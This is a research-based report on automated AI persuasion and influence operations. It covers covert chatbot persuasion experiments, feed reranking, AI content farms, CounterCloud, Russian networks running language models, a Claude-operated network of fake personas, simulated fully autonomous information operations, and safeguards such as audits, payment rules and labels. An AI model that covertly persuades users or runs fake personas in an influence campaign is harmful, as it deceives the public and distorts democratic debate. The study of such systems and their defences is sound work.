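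The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and changed behaviour mainly among those who did. If the gardening channel selected for signatures on a peat petition, it would therefore probably get better at mobilising existing supporters, and the operator could mistake the additional signatures for evidence that the channel was changing people's minds.

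### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In the experiments so far, people were certain to receive the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

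Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. The views of people who received the message moved only a little more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings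 had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could persuade more effectively only by making the persuasion more obvious.

The operator of a content loop can pick the subject of every video, which is an advantage over this chatbot. However, viewers can scroll past a lecture on peat more easily than chatbot users can ignore the reply to their own question. A passing remark in a 150-word gardening script would be about as long as the chatbot's asides, and there is little reason to expect it to have more effect.

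### What altered feeds do to attitudes

Platforms can change what people see without them having to notice, and several teams have tested this on real feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange feeds on X during the 2024 American election campaign. After three days of normal use, a language model was used for a week to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic views. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

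In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X, where they spent six months testing five ranking systems meant to promote constructive content. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) instead assigned people to either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one.

| Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
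|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| More hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Constructive ranking (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | 6 months | Polarisation down by 0.03 standard deviations |
| Algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
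| Algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that two degrees is about the change produced by three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States. The experiment's margins of error are wide, though, and the true effects could be close to zero or twice as large. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the survey after the experiment.

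Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly in either direction. A loop that measured only those figures would not have detected the shift in its audience's feelings about the other party.

Switching off a feed's algorithm may have no effect on political attitudes because the algorithm has already changed which accounts a person follows. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. The same process may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one in 2020. That result may therefore be weaker evidence than many people thought that feeds have little political influence.

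#### Five months with video creators

The closest thing to a test of a content loop's output used human creators. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five video creators from August to December 2024. Some creators were progressive and mostly political. Others made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally discussed a policy. A third set was entirely non-political. The strongest encouragement was $20 for correct answers on each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content.

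People with this incentive watched an average of 11 to 15 videos by each creator. Those assigned to either kind of progressive creator moved to the left by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on various measures, and their donations shifted towards liberal causes by about 10 percentage points. They were no more likely to vote or protest. Part of the difference arose because the non-political group moved to the right, probably because they spent more time on platforms where conservative content was popular.

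The mostly apolitical creators posted far fewer political videos than the political ones but had about as much influence. Viewers rated them as more informative and trustworthy, and the effects were greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators. This suggests that a channel selected for engagement could become persuasive by building an audience with videos about tomatoes and mentioning peat a few times a year. It is unclear whether viewers would form the same attachment to an automated channel, particularly if they knew it was automated.

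### The sceptical case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that the internet already offers far more misleading content than anyone could read, so making it cheaper to produce need not increase how much people consume. They considered demand more important than supply, because most people see little misinformation and those who see a lot tend to seek it out. In their view, better fakes would add little because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough, and personalisation would not change much because most attempts at mass persuasion have small effects.

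Evidence on chatbots supports the premise about attention. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose petition results are among the largest, also suspect that the main obstacle to persuading people to act is getting them to engage at all.

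A content loop is a partial exception because it selects for attention. But if viewers leave during the remark about peat, a loop that selects for watch time will remove it. To persuade anyone, the operator has to exempt the message from selection or find a message that attracts viewers. Hostile political messages might attract them. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, although hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

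Demand looks less fixed than the sceptics suggest. Stray and colleagues cite several studies showing that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy content is relatively rare, which supports the sceptics. But the experiment with X's algorithm shows that supply can create demand. Although nobody had asked them to, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account.

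Effects are small for covert asides and rearranged feeds, but larger for conversations that people have agreed to have. Following a trusted creator over time has effects between these two, which Chmel and colleagues judge larger than those of typical campaign messages. Personalisation has added little, as sceptics expected.

#### Small effects, repeated and spread

Small effects can add up. If a message changes the minds of 1 per cent of ten million people, that is 100,000 people, which could decide a close election. But the 1 per cent is uncertain. In the experiment on basic income, the margin of error for the one-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, which would cancel out some of the effects.

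Another reply is that experiments with a single message miss the effect of repetition, which makes statements seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) points out that propagandists have long posted identical text from many accounts, and examines how language models could strengthen the tactic by rewording the text. The field evidence on repetition is mixed. The effect of covert persuasion by a chatbot did not clearly grow over eight weeks, and six months of constructive ranking had no larger an effect than a week of reranking on X, though the two changed feeds in different ways. Only the creators' followers changed substantially after months of exposure, and they had reason to trust the source.

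Content can also change what people think others believe. In a Facebook experiment, *The Influence of the Vocal Few* showed new audiences the same posts with two comments already beneath them. The comments affected how people engaged with the posts, most strongly in conservative areas, where engagement had been lowest. Generating two comments with a language model costs almost nothing, and readers may take them for a sample of public opinion.

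The effect on trust may be the hardest to reverse. If people resist a disaster picture once they suspect it is artificial, large numbers of generated pictures could make them resist genuine ones too. This could happen even if no single generated picture persuaded anyone, though no experiment described here tested it directly.

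## Who runs such loops, and how automatic are they?

Advertising platforms run the most automatic content loops in everyday use. Their software already chooses the audience and the price, and it increasingly makes the advertisement too. Content farms publish on a huge scale, but outsiders can rarely tell how much of the work people still do. People ran the political campaigns that investigators have uncovered, and they used models mainly to produce text, pictures and voices. Fully automated political campaigns have so far appeared only in demonstrations and simulations.

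### Advertising at Meta

Meta sells its automated advertising under the name Advantage+. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective (such as sales), a budget, a country, and some text, pictures or video, and Meta's software determines who sees which version, where in Meta's apps they see it, and at what price.

A campaign counts as Advantage+ only if software divides the budget, chooses the audience and places the advertisements. If an advertiser rules out even one placement, the whole campaign loses its place in the automated tier. Most of the audience details an advertiser enters are now only suggestions, but location and minimum age are still strict limits.

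Rijo traces this design to 2021, when Apple cut off Meta's access to most of the device identifiers it had used to track people from an ad to a purchase. Meta then had to estimate statistically which ads led to purchases, which took more data than any single advertiser had. When Meta launched automated shopping campaigns in 2022, advertisers could choose them or keep control. In January 2025, Meta removed the option to exclude people by detailed characteristics. By the third quarter of that year, according to the trade news site PPC Land, campaigns for sales, apps and sales leads could start with end-to-end automation.

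Meta's evidence that automation works comes from its own tests. In 2022 it reported a 12 per cent lower cost per purchase across 15 A/B tests, and it later cited 22 per cent better performance without detailed exclusions. Amazon Ads (2026) similarly reports click-through rates "up to 37%" higher for a tool that generates and adjusts display advertisements automatically. That figure is a maximum, so the typical gain could be much smaller.

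Marketing Dive reported in autumn 2025 that Meta's end-to-end automated advertising had passed $60 billion in annualised revenue, a little under a third of Meta's total advertising revenue at the time. The conditions for Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising product, concern budget, audience and placement, so a campaign can qualify with a video that people wrote and filmed. The figure therefore does not measure spending on generated advertisements.

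Meta has since been adding generative tools. In June 2026 it was testing one that shows marketers which advertisements are performing and why, then helps them generate new ones from that analysis. PPC Land (2026) describes each round of results as informing the next, so this is a content loop in which a marketer still takes part. Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026) reports that in October Meta presented AI agents that create and optimise campaigns inside its advertising software. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes another new tool, which makes variants of a video by changing its length, sound, captions or final scene.

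Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants advertisers to supply only their objectives and financial details. Meta currently describes a slightly larger role for them. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that advertisers will provide context and guidance and leave the rest to Meta. An advertiser who accepts every default would still decide what to sell and how much to spend, but might not know which claims the software had identified as most effective, or for which audiences.

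### Google, TikTok and the youngest audience

Google's Performance Max and TikTok's Smart+ work similarly. Kopp (2026) writes in *The Persuasion Pipeline* that Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok each have a system in which advertisers set business objectives and AI makes nearly every other decision. Automation can extend to creative planning, as in the video system that ByteDance tested on TikTok, whose planning model learned from clicks.

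Kopp wrote the June 2026 report for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American group that campaigns on privacy and children's rights online. It argues that commercial AI now surrounds children and teenagers with a continuous loop. Kopp divides this loop into six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, content generation, interaction (for example with a chatbot) and measurement. The measurement results feed back into data collection and improve the next cycle.

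A platform can aim advertisements at teenagers without anybody choosing to. Suppose a drinks company shows an advertisement to 1,000 teenagers and 1,000 adults, and 60 of the teenagers click but only 20 of the adults. Software that looks for more people like the 80 who clicked will learn mostly from teenagers, because they make up three quarters of the group. It may pick up on the games they watch or the hours they keep, without ever using their age. A minimum age set by the advertiser would prevent this only for users whose age the platform knows or guesses correctly.

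Kopp also argues that software that predicts who will respond to an advertisement is in effect assessing how susceptible people are. Clicks are not enough to show this, since a teenager who clicks on an advertisement for trainers may already have wanted a pair. Whether teenagers are susceptible to the advertisement or already want the product matters less if the product is harmful, because finding those most likely to buy it is harmful too.

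Chatbots could extend the loop into conversation. Kopp counts seven of nine large companies as confirmed or likely to show ads inside AI chat, use chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Because the count includes likely cases, it is better evidence of the industry's direction than of what children encounter today.

### Content farms

Unlike advertisers, who pay platforms for attention, content farms hope platforms will pay them. Farms adopted image generators before video generators were good enough. In a 2024 study, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, and others ran scams. One generated picture got about 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook also showed such pictures to people who followed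 none of the pages, and some commenters did not seem to realise the pictures were artificial.

In late 2025 the video-editing company Kapwing examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all. It found 278 that published only low-quality AI-generated video. Together they had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated their earnings at about $117 million a year. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 short videos that YouTube showed it were AI-generated.

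A survey of popular channels leaves out every farm that failed, so we cannot tell from it how well a typical farm does. The 21 per cent share in the second test comes from one new account with no viewing history, and an established user's feed could look quite different.

In 2025 the European research group AI Forensics identified 354 TikTok accounts devoted to AI-generated material, without starting from popularity charts. In one month, these accounts published about 43,000 posts and collected 4.5 billion views. That is an average of about four posts a day per account and 105,000 views per post, though a few hits probably account for much of the views. Some accounts posted as many as 70 times a day, which suggests that software did the publishing.

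#### How the payments work

Cheap production changes which ideas are worth trying. Suppose a farm spends 50 cents on each of 100 clips, and a platform pays 5 cents per thousand views. If 99 clips get 200 views each, they earn about a dollar between them. If the last one gets two million views, it earns $100, and the farm doubles its money. A studio that spent $500 on each clip would lose nearly everything with the same audience. (All these prices are invented.)

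In this example, the platform's recommender tests the clips by showing each one to a few people and then showing the successful one to many more. The farm can therefore profit from a fixed pipeline, without a bandit algorithm or a model trained on clicks. If its operator sees the hit and orders a hundred variations, the arrangement becomes a human-steered loop. View counts alone can't distinguish the fixed pipeline from the human-steered loop.

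Payments from the platforms themselves sustain some of this work. The news site 404 Media reported in 2024 that a Facebook bonus programme was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for popular posts, including bizarre AI-generated pictures. Other farms earn money from advertising on their own websites. In an account held by the AI Incident Database, a journalist describes hiring a freelancer to build a partisan news site. Within hours the site was ready to automatically rewrite other outlets' articles to favour one candidate in a real United States Senate race, and to publish the results. The journalist could have started earning advertising revenue within weeks. The same site could therefore serve a political client or simply make money from readers who liked its slant.

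### CounterCloud

CounterCloud, the best-known demonstration of automated propaganda, appeared in 2023. Its developer, who used the name Nea Paw, built it to read articles and social media posts, choose which ones to answer, and write rebuttals under the names of invented journalists. In the main test, it answered Russian state media with pro-American material. Paw chose which opinions it would promote or oppose and which sources it would read. The software made the remaining decisions and, by Paw's account, ran for three days without human involvement.

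CounterCloud cost less than $400 a month to run, and Paw judged its output convincing about 90 per cent of the time. But Paw did not publish the articles or posts, according to Dhaka Tribune's *It takes only $400 to develop AI bot machines* (2023), which reprints a *Wired* report. No audience saw the material, so the system received no engagement figures, which makes it a highly automatic pipeline rather than a loop by the definitions used here.

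DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found the articles and the journalists' profiles fairly convincing, but noted that getting fake content widely shared is hard. Advertisers openly buy distribution from the platform, but a covert campaign has to make content that the recommender promotes, spread it through fake accounts or pay influencers to share it. The $400 doesn't include payments to influencers.

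### Political campaigns in the wild

Real campaigns have used generative models mainly to produce more content. CopyCop is a Kremlin-backed Russian network led by John Mark Dougan, a fugitive from the United States. It ran versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own computers to write for more than 300 fake news websites, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). The number of sites does not show how many people read them.

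WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, used cloned voices to change what real people appeared to be talking about. More than 600 Telegram channels shared its generated material, as did automated accounts on X and Bluesky. In 2025, the campaign also reached TikTok, where 13 accounts collected 3 million views before TikTok demoted them. A view means only that a video appeared on someone's screen.

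The total can mislead, as an older operation shows. In 2016 the Russian Internet Research Agency ran a large Twitter campaign with human staff. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the agency's content, and that the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also aimed to spread distrust, so a lack of effect on votes does not prove that the campaign failed.

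Some campaigns may target software rather than people. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues infer that its main target is the software that collects text for training language models. For such a network, what chatbots later repeat would be a better measure of success than clicks.

#### What the model companies have found

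Companies that run language models on their own servers can see how customers use them, including parts of campaigns that platforms can't see. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for political clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether a persona should like, share, answer or ignore other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. The operator seems to have preferred steady contact to a few big successes.

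This was more automatic than writing with a chatbot, because the model made many small decisions that employees of a troll farm used to make. People still chose the clients and the political aims. Closing a content loop also requires changing the next message because the last one did badly, which is different from deciding how to answer somebody's post.

OpenAI has rated the influence campaigns it finds on a six-level scale of how far they spread. Its first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, covered five from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and none rated above the second level. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that appeared to involve hundreds of human operators and thousands of fake accounts. The number of operators suggests that it was not close to fully automated.

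Writing quality may not be what limits these campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The campaign got more text for its money, but the increased output did not necessarily attract more readers.

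Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, argues in an article for King's College London that serious operators should not be expected to appear in the companies' reports. An operator who relies on a company's model risks exposure and loss of access, whereas the company cannot see what an operator does with a downloaded model. CopyCop ran a downloaded model, and investigators found the operation through its websites. The disclosed cases may therefore over-represent careless operators. This does not mean that a highly successful hidden campaign exists, because a campaign that reaches millions of people must leave traces on the platforms where they see it.

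### A whole campaign on simulated users

Researchers can study more automatic campaigns in simulation without exposing anyone to propaganda. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 language-model agents on a small simulated social network. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the candidate. One version ran a complete content loop, in which the ten campaigners received their engagement figures every five rounds, proposed changes and adopted the most common ideas.

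The loop added little to the campaigners' coordination. In another version they learned only who their teammates were, and they coordinated nearly as well. They shared one another's posts more and their messages became more alike, although nobody had told them how to cooperate. The experiment had only three runs per version and one campaigner for every four ordinary users, so it is better evidence of how easily such agents coordinate than of how they would fare on a real platform.

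*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign on a far larger scale, with 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 AI operators privately guided by an AI manager. The campaign had ten phases, including audience research, writing, amplification and a review in which the manager could change course. People set the target, the direction of change and the limits before each run, and the models then chose every action.

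One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects at the same time. Another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired each run with a run of the same simulated population without a campaign. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first campaign raised average trust in Russia by 0.130 points and average support for eating insects by 0.132, and the second lowered average trust in public institutions by 0.336.

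#### Where the numbers come from

These numbers depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. When a simulated user encountered a post, a language model judged its relevance, direction and persuasiveness. If the post qualified, the user's score changed by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × the user's own weight × repetition × rate for the topic × direction × the judge's confidence

In an invented example, a post attacking public institutions has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the user's trust in its source is 0.4, and the judge's confidence is 0.8. If the topic's rate is 0.1, the direction is −1 and the other two factors are 1, the user's trust falls by 0.016 points. About 21 such encounters would produce the average shift of 0.336. If the researchers had set the topic's rate twice as high, the campaign's effect would have roughly doubled. The result therefore can't show how far real people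 would move, and Olejnik and colleagues state that they do not estimate real-world persuasion.

The simulation is more informative about how content travels. About half of the simulated users had a recorded interaction with a campaign account. The simulator processed about 50 encounters per user on each topic in the first campaign and 60 in the second. By the end, 43 per cent of ordinary users' measured posts were about public institutions, compared with 3 per cent about Russia and 1 per cent about eating insects. Yet the shifts on Russia and insects were almost equal. An analyst who judged the first campaign by how much people talked about each topic would have wrongly concluded that it worked much better on Russia than on insects.

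In a separate account, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik draws the bolder conclusion that AI systems can now operate a whole information campaign. This fairly describes the actions, since no person chose them one by one. But the simulation gave the campaign help that a real operator would not have. The manager received figures on how the population's beliefs were changing, which would require a very large survey on a real platform. The campaign also controlled one account in eleven, a ratio that would take 10 million fake accounts on a platform with 100 million ordinary users.

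The design also leaves the value of the feedback unclear, because the researchers compared each campaign with no campaign, so the difference includes everything the operators did. Running the same campaign without the manager's revised guidance would show how much the adaptation contributed. The main runs also used one model, Gemma 4 31B, both to write the campaign's posts and to judge how persuasive they were, and a model may rate writing in its own style too highly. A larger run with 100,000 users and 10,000 operators showed that the software could handle that scale, but the evidence on changes in belief comes from the smaller, paired runs.

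### The swarm warning

IO Factory builds on the best-known warning about automated political influence, a paper by Schroeder and colleagues that *Science* published in January 2026. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared objectives while varying what they write, and adapt to engagement in real time. By this definition, the agents also need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to spot because they tended to repeat the same message on a schedule.

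The central concern is that one operator can fake agreement among many people. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Ten strangers' independent recommendations of a candidate are some evidence in the candidate's favour, but if one operator controls all ten accounts, their agreement is no better evidence than a single recommendation, and readers can't easily tell that this is happening.

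The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming* (2026) summarised the paper as predicting swarms that could ultimately end democracy. Schroeder and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself. They call the routes to harm conditional and expect them to depend on how platforms rank content and earn money. They also mention trends that could reduce the danger, such as growing scepticism of unverified material and a return to established news outlets.

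They forecast that swarms may become "increasingly self-optimizing", running millions of small A/B tests and spreading the winning versions at machine speed. Software could generate that many versions, but the tests would also need an audience. By the formula given earlier, distinguishing a response rate of 2 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent takes about 27,600 showings. The 3 million TikTok views that Operation Overload obtained would be enough for about 109 such tests.

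The 354 TikTok accounts that AI Forensics studied together had enough views for about 163,000 tests a month, or 225 an hour. They could run the thousands per hour that Schroeder and colleagues also mention only if the difference between versions were as large as that between 2 and 4 per cent. A swarm could learn faster from written replies, which carry more information than a click, or by using a bandit algorithm to drop weak versions early. But a campaign without an audience could not run millions of tests, however fast its models write.

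### Grading systems by degree

Schroeder and colleagues propose four levels. At the first, people use models to write, translate or vary messages. At the second, many artificial personas spread coordinated content under substantial human direction. At the third, agents respond to engagement and adjust their messages or targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which they regard as speculative, the agents also revise their intermediate objectives and redistribute the work among themselves. Simply asking whether swarms exist would either group CopyCop with a large network of adaptive agents or ignore everything short of such a network.

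The table sets out the evidence that such a grading would need, including one commercial system for comparison.

| System | Status | What ran automatically | What came back | What people decided | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Advantage+ | In commercial use | Audience, placement, price and some creative work | Clicks, purchases | Objective, budget, source material | More than $60 billion in annualised revenue |
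| 354 TikTok accounts | Observed from outside | Generation and, for some, probably publishing | Unknown | Unknown | 4.5 billion views in a month |
| Client network found by Anthropic | Observed by the model's provider | Comments, and the choice of posts to like, share or answer | Other people's posts | Clients and political aims | Tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing viral |
| CounterCloud | Built as a demonstration | Choice of articles, writing | Nothing from an audience | Opinions and sources | None |
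| IO Factory | Simulated | Every action after the start | Exposure and simulated beliefs | Target, direction, limits | Simulated users only |

CopyCop's known use of Llama fits the first level. The network that Anthropic found fits the second and has a little of the third, since a model chose whom to answer. CounterCloud is harder to place because independence and adaptation rise together on the ladder, and it needed less supervision than either of these but could not adapt to an audience. IO Factory reaches at least the third level. It also reaches the fourth if the manager's revised guidance counts as a new intermediate objective rather than just a new tactic.

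Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence campaigns at scale, and they expect mixtures of people and software to come first, partly because of language. Their work concerns Africa, where models perform much worse in many local languages than in English. A campaign there would need local people to catch mistakes that reveal a persona as fake. The same weakness affects software that looks for such campaigns, so it does not simply protect speakers of those languages.

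People can also contribute a real identity, which software lacks. In what researchers call cyborg propaganda, a central system writes many versions of a message, and supporters choose one, perhaps edit it, and post it from their own accounts. Because the accounts are genuine and a person approves every post, the campaign would look barely automated by most of the measures above. But if the system offers each supporter only the versions that did best with earlier audiences, software has already made most of the selection.

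## What can limit the harm?

The operator of a content loop chooses its metric, checks its claims and decides when it publishes. The platform controls access, payment and reach, and the law can place duties on operators, platforms and the companies that supply the models. The operator's safeguards can be the most precise, because only the operator sees every draft and score. But few rules require operators to adopt them, and some safeguards reduce the clicks that earn the operator money.

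### Changing what the loop selects for

The most direct safeguard is a metric closer to what viewers would endorse later. In the invented results for the gardening channel, 90 per cent of viewers were glad they had watched the plain answer, compared with 60 per cent for the demonstration. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that difference takes 29 survey answers per video, or 2,900 viewers per video if one in a hundred answers. Telling 60 per cent from 65 takes about 1,470 answers per video, or 147,000 viewers. A small channel can therefore use surveys to drop a style that viewers regret, but it will still need clicks to choose between two decent titles.

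Survey answers are a proxy too, and a loop that selects for them may end up producing flattery, as Meta's chatbot team found with thumbs-up reactions. YouTube has been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate "AI slop" (low-quality generated material) on a five-point scale. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports concerns about how accurate the answers will be.

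Return visits are easier to measure. In TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*, YouTube's Halprin says that viewers find emotionally manipulative videos off-putting and don't want to return to the channel, or perhaps even to the platform. If so, a loop steered by return visits would automatically drop some of these videos, though it would keep any that brought viewers back by making them uneasy.

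A short optimisation horizon limits a different harm, the gradual reshaping of an audience's tastes. For the reasons given earlier, scoring each post only on its first day isn't enough. Scoring posts only on the responses of people new to the channel helps more, because the channel hasn't yet shaped their tastes. But newcomers know little about a channel except its titles and thumbnails, so this metric favours clickbait.

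### Checking claims and approving posts

El-Sayed and Brown (2024) argue that existing safeguards focus on the outcomes of persuasion and neglect harm from the process. Requiring a source for every claim acts on the process, as do the penalties for forbidden tactics that worked in the Old Bailey experiment.

A penalty for false titles may be too small to change which title wins. If a false title gets 90 clicks and an accurate one gets 50, deducting 30 clicks leaves the false title ahead. A filter that rejects false titles before the test avoids this trade-off, but selecting for clicks magnifies the filter's mistakes. Suppose a loop generates 100 titles in each round, ten of them false, and the filter has a 90 per cent chance of catching each false one. At least one will get through in about 65 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if false titles attract the most clicks, the loop will publish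 one each time that happens. With a filter that catches 99 per cent, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. Neither filter would stop a title that misleads with true statements.

Human approval can catch what a filter misses, if the reviewer has time. Someone who reviews 300 items in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without a break. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had three minutes per answer and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. If the loop also counts each rejection as a failure, it will learn what the reviewer tends to approve.

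Reviewers may use their time better by approving the loop's rules. One stored instruction, such as "warn of a danger to pets", can shape hundreds of posts, and a person can read it in seconds. This works only if the loop stores its rules in readable form, which a model trained on clicks doesn't do.

### Comparing the loop with a control

An operator can test whether selection has changed the content by continuing to produce a few posts from the loop's original instruction, on the same topics as the rest. A checker then looks for unsupported claims in both sets without knowing which is which. The Twitter audit similarly used the chronological feed as its control.

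Such audits need far more posts to detect small changes than large ones. Detecting a rise in unsupported claims from 5 to 25 per cent takes about 46 posts of each kind, while detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about 1,100. El and Zou checked 1,024 sales pitches, but reliably detecting a rise as small as the one they reported for Llama's pitches after text feedback would take about 36,000 of each kind. An audit also finds only what its checklist covers, so one that checks only whether claims are true would miss a channel growing steadily more frightening without making false claims.

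### Access, payment and fake accounts

Platforms can withdraw API access, and the quotas and audits described earlier already slow some loops. TikTok's requirement that a user preview and approve each video is in effect compulsory human review, and it has the same weakness when one person approves hundreds of videos. Quotas limit how many videos a loop can post, but not how many people see them. A loop that posts three thoroughly tested videos a day stays within every limit mentioned so far, and one misleading video can reach millions of people.

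Payment rules address the loop's purpose more directly. YouTube pays only for content made for viewers' enjoyment or education "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views". A self-adjusting loop that maximises views is built only to get views, but reviewers see its videos, not its code. They can withdraw payment from a whole channel if its videos look mass-produced, but a channel whose videos differ in substance may keep earning.

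In July 2026 YouTube reworded these rules without changing what they forbid. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) lists three categories of content that can't earn money. One is generic or repetitive content, and another is AI personas that pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. The third includes videos that rely on "emotionally manipulative formulas", such as a series about animals in exaggerated peril. A loop could arrive at such a formula without anyone choosing it, and the rule would still apply.

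YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day, too many for its reviewers to check, so they may concentrate on a channel's newest and most viewed videos. This is a good way to review content loops, because their most successful tactics show up in their most viewed videos, but reviewers check those videos only after people have watched them. According to Constantin, the 16 channels that YouTube terminated in January 2026 had already collected 4.7 billion views.

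A platform has to enforce such rules more consistently as production becomes cheaper. The invented content farm described earlier spent $50 on 100 clips and earned about $101. It would break even if the platform withheld half of its payments on average. If each clip cost 5 cents instead of 50, the platform would have to withhold about 95 per cent.

The newest payment rule, from YouTube, covers AI-generated music. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as part of an effort to connect fans with music made by people. *YouTube Tightens Subscription-Payout Rules for Fully AI-Generated Music* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a narrower rule that excludes fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts and may still allow payment for tracks that people contributed to. Neither version affects operators who earn their money elsewhere, such as sellers of gardening courses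 or political consultants.

Platforms also act against networks of fake accounts. Their rules generally depend on who controls the accounts and whether they deceive people about it, so the platform needn't decide whether each post is true. YouTube also bars creators in its payment programme from artificially inflating views, likes or watch time, which protects honest operators' loops from learning from bot activity. But the number of accounts a platform removes doesn't show how many it missed. TikTok demoted Operation Overload's accounts only after they had millions of views, and a campaign that works through real supporters' accounts may not break any rule against fake accounts.

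### Labels and provenance

Researchers have run more experiments on labels than on most other platform measures, with mixed results. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants tended to assume that labeled headlines were written entirely by AI.

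People can doubt a text's accuracy and still be persuaded by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy and interest in a policy, but had no significant effect on support for it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* also found that the policy messages described earlier were about as persuasive with a label as without one.

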